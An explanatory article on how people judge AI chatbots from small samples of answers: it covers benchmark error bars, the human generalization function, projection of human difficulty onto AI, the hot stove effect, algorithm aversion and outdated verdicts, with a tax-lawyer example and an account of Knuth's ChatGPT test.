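| Standard | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all 100 tries | 30% | 30% |
| Right on at least 90 | 36% | 33% |
| Right on at least 51 | 47% | 39% |

GPT-4o therefore answered about 30% of the questions correctly every time, and another 17% correctly usually but not always. A person who asked one of the questions in the second group once would probably see a correct answer and have no sign that the next one might be wrong. The researchers suggest the strictest standard for work that can tolerate no errors, and the loosest for systems that take a majority vote over several answers.

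Meincke and colleagues also report that at the strictest standard neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they set at 25%. That baseline is too high for someone who guesses afresh each time, because they would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row. Only a guesser who picked one answer to each question and stuck to it would reach 25%.

Politeness made no consistent difference to the overall scores. On individual questions, however, GPT-4o's success rate with "Please" ranged from 63 points lower to 61 points higher than with "I order you". The researchers picked out the largest gaps from 198 questions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a 60-point gap over 100 tries. Faghih and colleagues later found that differences on individual questions also cancelled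 out overall with other models. Both models in the Wharton study are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from these percentages.

### Telling two systems apart

Many informal testers compare chatbots side by side, which takes even more trials than checking one. Suppose one chatbot succeeds 90% of the time and another 95%, so the first fails twice as often. If the lawyer gives each chatbot a different set of ten questions, the better one scores higher only 48% of the time. The worse one scores higher 18% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time.

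To work out how many trials are enough, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and a 20% risk of missing a real one. A success rate p contributes p(1 − p) to the uncertainty, which is 0.09 for the first chatbot and 0.0475 for the second. The number of trials needed per chatbot is the sum of these two values, multiplied by 7.85 (a constant set by the two accepted risks) and divided by the square of the gap between the success rates, 0.05². This gives about 432, and a slightly more careful version of the formula gives 435.

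Giving both chatbots the same questions can reduce this number, because a hard question is then hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing systems question by question for this reason. In the best case, where the weaker chatbot fails every question the stronger one fails, plus another 5% of all the questions, about 150 shared questions are enough.

Repeating questions helps more when comparing two systems than when measuring one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers from many benchmarks and found that, when two models answer the same questions, chance variation in their answers usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that differences in question difficulty cause most of the uncertainty in a single model's score, because much of that uncertainty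 cancels when one model's results are subtracted from another's. In Miller's illustrative calculation for a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Benchmarks need error bars too

A benchmark with hundreds of questions is still a sample. Miller treats its questions as a random draw from all those that might have been written for it. The standard error of the score is then the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a chatbot that gets 80% of 500 tax questions right, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. With 115 questions, the size of the German tax benchmark, the range would be about 73% to 87% if each answer were simply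 right or wrong. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, because in a plausible case it takes 969 to detect a difference of three points.

Similar questions are a problem for benchmarks as well. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled.

Many published rankings are less certain than they look. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their programming agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A two-point improvement that a developer announces after one run may therefore be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs were too close to separate with 95% confidence.

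The standard formula breaks down on small tests. If a model gets everything right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the error bar has no width, as though the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% error bars contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. They recommend either Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula or a beta distribution that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. The simulation gave the beta method some advantage because it drew the true success rates from that same flat distribution, but Wilson's formula makes no such assumption and also performed well.

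In the lawyer's original test, one of the chatbot's five answers was slightly off. If she counts that as a failure, the standard formula puts the chatbot's failure rate between −15% and 55%, and Wilson's formula puts it between 4% and 62%.

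## How do people predict an AI's other answers from the few they have seen?

The tax lawyer might ask her chatbot a thousand questions over a year, but she has tested it on only five, so her verdict is mostly a prediction about questions she hasn't asked yet. She is more likely to reason from one topic to another than to treat the five as a random sample of the thousand, as a statistician would. After a good answer on capital gains tax, she will probably trust the chatbot with other capital gains questions and perhaps with inheritance tax, but her opinion of its restaurant recommendations won't change. Her verdict will be accurate only if the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses are where she expects them to be.

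### When people choose what to delegate

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of reasoning the "human generalization function". The function takes a question and a model's answer, and returns how strongly a person believes the model would answer another question correctly. People then delegate to the model the questions for which that belief is strong enough.

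Performance in use can therefore differ from performance on a benchmark. On a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, so a model that can answer everything another model can, and more, never scores lower. In use, people give each model the questions they think it can handle, and they may give the more capable model questions it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues describe two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that Model 2 can do all of mathematics.

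| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a fixed test of all 300 | 100 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| Questions the user delegates | 100 | 300 |
| Correct among those delegated | 100 (100%) | 200 (67%) |
| Wrong answers she receives | 0 | 100 |

Model 2 scores twice as high on the fixed test, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong. She gets 100 more right answers from Model 2 than from Model 1, but also 100 more wrong ones. She is therefore better off with Model 1 if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is often true of tax advice.

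Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal like this is possible whenever one model can do everything another can, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. But the proof shows only that some pattern of delegation would produce a reversal, so experiments are needed to find out whether people delegate that way.

### What people infer from one answer

In one survey, paid online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from two benchmarks covering 79 tasks, including law, history and logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements.

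In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs left people's estimates unchanged. For example, most people would learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used mostly those.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained on the survey to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers influence people more than right ones. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change a belief and a 32% chance that a right one would.

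Some of these inferences fail badly. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a second, almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared how well people's expectations matched the actual answers of eight models, all released by 2023. The comparison allowed for users who weigh mistakes differently. A user who delegates a question only when she is at least 50% sure of a right answer treats a mistake as no worse than a missed opportunity, while one who insists on 99% treats a mistake as 99 times worse.

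At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best match of the eight models, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. At 99%, it had the worst, with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, with 0.392. The researchers conclude that people can become overconfident in larger models, delegate too much to them, and get worse results when mistakes have serious consequences.

This is a plausible danger, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap between the best and worst models at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and the results table has no error bars. The researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of real people's beliefs.

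At the 99% threshold, the score also barely reflects how often a model is wrong. It measures almost entirely how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. The figures mean that people would be, on average, roughly 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. GPT-4 may score slightly worse because people see it succeed more often and so trust it more in general. But it also gives fewer wrong answers for people to be overconfident about, so a cautious user might still have suffered fewer mistakes with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

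### Uneven capability and human projection

Model 2's gap in calculus is strange because no human mathematician would have it. This uneven capability, where an AI fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard, is often called the jagged frontier, a term from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

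In a well-known early example, ChatGPT passed a business school exam but couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". Such failures have become rarer, but *Humanity's First Exam* found that even the best models still got some easy prompts wrong when they had to succeed consistently.

Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) separate this into the assumption that an agent has a single level of ability within a field, so a more able agent does better on every task, and the assumption that tasks rank in difficulty as they do for people. Both assumptions work well for school pupils, and the statistical models behind standardised tests rely on similar ones.

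Together, these assumptions make a wrong answer to an easy question look very bad. Suppose the lawyer has a new trainee who is equally likely to be competent or weak. A competent trainee gets a simple question about a filing deadline wrong 1% of the time, and a weak one 20% of the time. On a hard question about foreign trusts, a competent trainee is wrong 40% of the time and a weak one 80%. If the trainee gets the deadline wrong, there is a 95% chance that he is weak. If he gets the foreign trusts question wrong, the chance is only 67%. A correct answer, however, is stronger evidence when the question is hard. A correct answer about foreign trusts raises the chance that he is competent to 75%, but a correct answer about the deadline raises it only to 55%.

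Suppose a good chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong and a poor one 30%, regardless of how hard people find them. After one mistake, the chance that the chatbot is poor is 75%, whichever question it got wrong. A lawyer who judged it as she would a trainee would be 95% sure it was poor after the missed deadline, and might stop using a system that could have helped her with foreign trusts. She would be right to worry about its deadlines, but the missed deadline isn't especially strong evidence about everything else.

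### What people expected ChatGPT to get right

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether ChatGPT fails more often on problems that people find harder. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adult participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5, answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success had almost no relation to how hard people found a problem, and it failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

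The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of a separate group who predicted other people's results. Part of this difference seems to come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, because among participants with an unusually high opinion of other people's mathematical ability, predictions fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT. The shallower slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

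Participants also saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their prediction for another, which was always a hard one. As the theory predicts, success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. The researchers' estimates imply that success on a typical hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than success on a typical easy one, while the difference for failures was only about 5 points.

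Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that part of the effect of successes may have a simpler explanation. Participants were predicting the result on a hard problem, and success on another hard problem is more directly relevant than success on an easy one. For failures, this difference in relevance would shift predictions in the opposite direction from the theory, which may have hidden some of the effect of projection.

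Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because someone who knows little about an AI has to start somewhere, and what humans find difficult is a familiar guide. Projection misleads people only when the AI's failures don't follow human difficulty. The mathematics results show this mismatch for one model from 2023, not for AI in general.

### Sixty chances to learn

Perhaps people stop projecting once they have seen enough results. In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard, with people solving only 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

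Half the participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest saw the same AI presented as a "black box", without any human-like features. At the end, everyone chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

| Final choice | Human-like presentation | Neutral presentation |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
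| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to projection. A participant who thinks of the AI as a kind of person sees it beat humans on hard problems and assumes it must beat them on easy ones too. The neutral presentation also lowered people's expectations from the start, but adjusting for this barely changed the gap in over-adoption.

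These percentages come from the second of two samples, in groups of only 59 and 58 people. In the first sample, of 309 people, the neutral presentation also reduced over-adoption but didn't lead more people to the best choice. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems were harder for people, so the researchers labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The change was reasonable, but it makes the result for the best choice less certain than the result for over-adoption.

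Over-adoption also lowered scores only slightly here. With ten problems of each kind, using the AI for everything gives 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for never using the AI. More than half of the people who worked with Morgan still made the best choice, so plenty of feedback can overcome projection even when an AI looks human, but someone who has seen five answers from a chatbot has had far less feedback.

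### Strange mistakes put parents off

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject.

Some of these mistakes look more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is unhelpful, but a person might have misheard the question that way. Advice about the best brand of baby food is just as unhelpful and much stranger. The researchers collected pairs of real mistakes like these that other parents had rated equally unhelpful but not equally reasonable.

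They then showed 905 current or expectant parents five conversations with Dewey. The first three were helpful and the same for everyone. In the last two, some participants saw Dewey make reasonable mistakes and others saw it make unreasonable ones. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. Of those who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75% more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones.

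All the mistakes came from the same chatbot, so its true accuracy was the same for both groups, and at least one group must have misjudged it. The effect on later behaviour is less certain because hardly anyone went on to use Dewey. Within three weeks, 3.3% of one group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the other (about six) had asked it a question.

### An experiment that found no clear difference

A similar prediction failed in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. They arranged for the tool to make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

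Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. They earned 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid about the same as those who had seen errors on hard ones (23 and 25 cents on average, a difference that was not statistically significant).

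| | Mathematics predictions | Parenting chatbot | Diagram tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | One result | Five conversations, two of them failures | Ten results and a summary of the error rate |
| What differed | Easy or hard problem | Strange or understandable mistake | Errors on simple or complex diagrams |
| What they did next | Stated a probability | Chose a free link | Bid money |
| Result | About 5 points more lost after an easy failure | 39% against 49% chose the chatbot | 23 against 25 cents, not significant |

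The results may conflict less than they seem to, because bids responded only weakly to the tool's success rate. That rate fell from 90% in the group that saw one error to 50% in the group that saw five, which should have lowered the value of using the tool by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six cents. One likely reason is that participants had to write their own descriptions for the tool, so their bids also reflected confidence in their own writing. Any effect of easy errors on bids would have shrunk in the same way. The margin of error was about plus or minus two cents, so the experiment can't rule out that easy errors matter about as much as two additional errors.

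When Anthis and colleagues asked people directly what they expected from AI, errors on easy tasks did lower those expectations significantly more than errors on hard tasks. This fits the mathematics experiment, which also measured stated beliefs.

The diagrams also appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the errors formed an obvious pattern, grouped at one end. The researchers suggest that people don't mind an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can see clearly where the weaknesses are, just as nobody distrusts a calculator because it can't hold a conversation. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average bid unchanged. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw only one result, so they had no pattern to learn.

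Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who saw five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after easy errors than after hard ones, while those who followed AI more closely did not. The researchers found this while exploring their data and hadn't predicted it, so it needs another test.

Projection seems to affect people's beliefs about an AI, but its effect on their actions is smaller and depends on how much else they know. A typical spot-check is more like the mathematics experiment than the diagram experiment, because the tester has a handful of unsorted results and no summary of the error rate.

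### One ability or many?

When people project, they partly assume that an AI has one general level of ability, and they seem to assume this more strongly about AI than about each other. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how well another person or an AI had done. The researchers chose AI systems and people with similar scores in each subject, and most participants saw the true scores after every estimate.

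Participants noticed that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but they still expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than another person's. The actual correlations were similar. When an AI did worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including two in which they were already underestimating it. After 16 sets of questions, their estimates still didn't match its actual strengths and weaknesses. These AI systems from before 2023 were much weaker than today's, but the finding is about how people judge AI.

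People's opinions of an AI also carry over between different kinds of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant that was set to be 30% accurate at grammar checking, 60% at travel planning and 90% at answering questions about pictures. People who rated the assistant ten points higher at the end of one task expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next. Participants also revised their estimates too slowly within each task, which helps to explain why early opinions last.

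Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task, which seems too strict. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Good grammar checking is therefore some evidence of good travel planning, at least when the alternative is a much weaker model. But this correlation is between models, so the lawyer can use it to choose between a strong chatbot and a weak one, but not to determine whether the strong one has a gap in foreign trusts.

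### Do professionals do better in their own field?

All these experiments used members of the public, mostly recruited online. The most relevant study for the lawyer would show professionals a few of an AI's answers in their own field and ask them to predict its other answers. The available studies of professionals measure something else, usually how well they work with an AI or whether they accept a particular answer.

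The consultants in the jagged frontier experiment come closest to expert spot-checkers, because they did realistic work from their own profession. According to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results on a set of creative product tasks. On a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interviews, 84.5% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Their expertise evidently didn't stop all of them from relying on the AI for a task it handled badly. But the researchers had designed the case to defeat GPT-4, so we can't infer much about ordinary work from the size of the drop. We also can't tell from a wrong answer what a consultant believed about the AI. Some may have trusted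 it because of earlier successes, and others may just have failed to check.

According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), attorneys who faced sanctions in the first wave of cases about invented citations often said they hadn't known that an AI could make things up, or had thought it was like a curated legal database such as Westlaw. If so, they based their expectations of AI not on a person but on a familiar tool, which may miss a case but doesn't invent one. However, these lawyers were defending themselves and had good reason to present their mistake as innocent.

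Examiners can draw broad conclusions from particular mistakes. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a committee marked language models' attempts at the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and described some mistakes as "cardinal errors" that exposed a lack of legal logic. That would be a natural conclusion about a human candidate, and it may also be right about these models, whose legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. But projecting human traits onto AI encourages this kind of inference, and the study didn't test whether cardinal errors predict a model's other failures better than ordinary errors do. The committee also warned that the best models' polished style could fool inexperienced lawyers, which suggests that experts are at least better at noticing failures.

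Even experts don't always notice when an AI's answer is wrong. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI outputs by how willing they were to rely on them. With an AI that could use tools, the researchers counted 49 cases of trust in a wrong answer and five of distrust in a right one. But they defined trust as ranking an output first, so a physician who doubted all the outputs would presumably still have counted as trusting one. By contrast, *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians who read chest X-rays with incorrect AI advice were right 25% of the time, the same as clinicians without AI, so the bad advice doesn't seem to have misled them much. Both studies examined how doctors handled the answer in front of them, and neither tested what they expected of the next one.

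A senior doctor's sense of where juniors go wrong may be a poor guide to where a language model will. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that clinicians make more errors when they are tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, whereas a model's accuracy can change when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. Both can fixate on a first impression, but not necessarily in the same cases. The doctor's experience may still help, because models learn from medical texts that people wrote and can pick up the same biases.

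Professionals probably project too, since the tendency comes from applying a method that works well on colleagues, whom they judge all the time. How strongly they do so is unknown. An experienced tax lawyer knows much better than a layperson which questions are easy, so a failure on one of them could seem even more damning to her. But she also knows excellent colleagues who are bad at foreign trusts, so she may be less inclined to assume that skill in one area implies skill in another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues call for experiments with experts who regularly work with AI. For example, researchers could show tax lawyers five of a chatbot's answers, ask them to predict its marks on fifty more, and compare their predictions with those of people who know nothing about tax.

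## Why do early verdicts last?

If the tax lawyer misjudges her chatbot on the first afternoon, a few months of regular use might correct her opinion. But if that afternoon went badly, she will probably stop using it and see no more answers, so she will keep her low opinion however good the chatbot is.

People repeat what worked and avoid what didn't, so they find out when their opinion of something is too high, because they keep acting on it, but not when it is too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March offer ordinary learning as an alternative explanation for resistance to change, which observers often attribute to character or culture.

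### Quitting at the first failure

Suppose a tool succeeds on 80% of tasks, and many people each plan to try it five times. Anyone who sees a failure stops immediately, and everyone judges the tool by the share of successes they saw.

| First failure | Share of users | Success rate they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Try 2 | 16% | 50% |
| Try 3 | 13% | 67% |
| Try 4 | 10% | 75% |
| Try 5 | 8% | 80% |
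| None in five tries | 33% | 100% |

About 59% of users quit within the first four tries with too low an estimate of the tool's reliability. Another 8% quit at the fifth with an accurate estimate of 80%, and the remaining 33% see no failures and estimate too high. The average estimate is 64%, although nobody miscounts. If everyone finished all five tries, the average would be 80%, and only 26% of users would estimate too low.

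The gap then widens. The users who saw no failure continue, and after 50 more tasks their average record is about 82%, which is nearly right. The quitters' estimates don't change. So as the remaining users' estimates become more accurate, the whole group's average estimate falls from 64% to 58%.

Most real users are more patient than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 81% of respondents had seen a chatbot give inaccurate information in the previous 30 days, but on average they still rated chatbots' answers as moderately accurate. Anyone who had given up on chatbots before then would have had no recent errors to report. Patience makes a large difference. If the users in the example forgave one failure and quit at the second, only 26% would quit and the average estimate would be 76%.

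The effect also appears when people keep using an option but use it less. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use an option less when they think it is worse. Suppose two of the lawyer's colleagues each try the same tool five times. The tool succeeds on 80% of tasks, but Ana sees three successes and Ben sees five. Ana then gives it five more tasks, and Ben gives it 50. On average, Ana's record rises from 60% to 70%, and Ben's falls from 100% to 82%. Both records started 20 points off, but Ana's is still ten points too low, while Ben's is only two points too high.

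Ben's opinion improves only because he notices the failures. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They were 19% slower with the tools of the time, but afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them time. Qi and Wang also cite a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A favourable verdict can therefore last as long as an unfavourable one if nothing reveals the mistakes.

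### Do people forgive machines less?

Special distrust of machines would strengthen the hot stove effect, because people would quit sooner, but the effect doesn't require it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their main task, participants played a business school's admissions officer. For each of a series of real former students, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions.

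One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. In other versions of the experiment, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, or chose between the model's predictions and another participant's.

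The model did better than people in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. But in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who hadn't seen its results, though in one study this difference could have been due to chance.

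Confidence in the model also fell more than people's confidence in their own predictions. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

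Some of the lost confidence was justified. Participants earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth, and the average earnings imply that only about 18% of the model's predictions were that accurate. Anyone who had expected much more from a model "put together by thoughtful analysts" was right to lower their expectations. But participants were wrong to prefer their own predictions, only about 14% of which were that accurate. They also chose minutes after seeing the results, so the experiments show how people form a verdict on a machine but not how long they keep it.

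*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

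These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who hadn't seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see the algorithms make mistakes.

The kind of task also matters. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that more than a billion people use Google Maps, yet studies have found people reluctant to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined one of the medical studies. Participants in that study preferred a human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when the AI's record was better. People may find a stated success rate more persuasive than one they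 have to work out from a series of visible mistakes.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This makes it hard to say how far any of these results apply to the tax lawyer. She is an expert, she compares the chatbot with her own judgement, and she has seen it make a mistake. People trusted algorithms less under each of these conditions. But she can rewrite every draft the chatbot gives her, which should make her more tolerant.

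### The product changes and the verdict stays

A lawyer's verdict that was once right can also go out of date when the model changes, as happened with ChatGPT's August update. Andrej Karpathy was describing this problem in April 2026 when he said that two groups were talking past each other. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that one group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes, while the other had watched the newest models reorganise entire codebases unaided.

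Even a recent trial can produce an out-of-date opinion. Willison based his warning about ChatGPT's voice mode on its stated knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) of April 2024. Somebody who tried voice mode two years later was therefore judging a model from the time of GPT-4o.

Similar complaints go back almost to the start of ChatGPT. In December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the Wharton report, who had asked audiences for a show of hands and found that almost everyone had used the free version but almost nobody had used GPT-4. Mollick thought that giving away the "bad" AI made people miss why users of the advanced systems were so impressed.

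Karpathy also argued that models had improved more at code and mathematics than at writing or advice, because developers can train a model more effectively when software can check its answers. If he is right, a lawyer who tested a chatbot's drafting in 2025 and never returned has missed less improvement than a programmer who did the same with code. She has still missed some improvement, given OpenAI's report of a large fall in factual errors on legal, medical and financial prompts.

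Even people who keep using a product can have an outdated opinion of it. Suppose the lawyer has given a chatbot 100 tasks and it has succeeded on 80. An update then raises its success rate to 95%. If she weights every task equally, her estimate after 20 more tasks will be only about 82%. She would do better to start a new count after each update, but she may not know when one has happened.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence of how many people judge AI by an old free version, and Karpathy was generalising from posts he had seen on social media.

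- **Paying and using go together.** Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, based on a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American adults, reports that people whose employer pays for an AI subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. This fits Karpathy's account, but people who already find AI useful at work are also more likely to get a subscription.
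- **Many people choose their own AI for work.** In the same survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 33% of those who used AI for work used a service from their employer, while 50% used a personal subscription or none. The second figure combines paying and non-paying users, so it can't show how many professionals rely on a free version.
- **Most adults don't use chatbots daily.** Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the share who do at about a quarter, from a survey of 5,119 adults that February. The rest have fewer chances to notice an improvement.
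- **Some non-users distrust AI.** In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, more than one in five Americans had no engagement with AI. Of these, 48% said they hadn't found a use for it and 37% said they didn't trust it. Either answer could come from someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up or from someone who never tried one.

Researchers could test this better by asking people when they last tried an AI, which version it was and how reliable they think AI is, then giving them a current model for a week and repeating the last question.

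### Donald Knuth's 20 questions

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*, published an early verdict on AI and later a change of mind. In April 2023 he thought of 20 questions while cycling home, and a graduate student put them to ChatGPT (Knuth, 2023). Among other things, Knuth asked for a sonnet that was also a haiku, a sentence made only of five-letter words, the number of chapters in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, and a prediction of whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday. He wrote all the questions before seeing any answers and published the answers in full, so other people can check his judgement, which is rarely possible with a spot-check.

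Knuth found the answers "extremely impressive" and thought the prose better than 99% of what people write. But many of the facts were wrong. ChatGPT said the novel *The Haj* has 51 chapters and an epilogue, when it has 77 chapters and no epilogue. (Knuth's own correction also contains a slip, saying the book has four parts and then listing five.) ChatGPT also discussed the NASDAQ's prospects without mentioning that the market is closed on Saturdays. Knuth remarked that the answer about the novel sounded so confident that hardly anyone who didn't know the book would have doubted it. He decided to leave research on such systems to others and called the topic "emphatically not for me".

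Knuth knew at the time that a better model existed, because the student had told him about GPT-4. In May 2023 his correspondent Stephen Wolfram gave GPT-4 a programming question that Knuth had asked, and Knuth thought the reply was the best possible. He added this to his published account, but it doesn't seem to have changed his general view much. Nearly three years later, he announced on his website's *Recent News* (2026) page that AI had greatly surprised him "for the first time".

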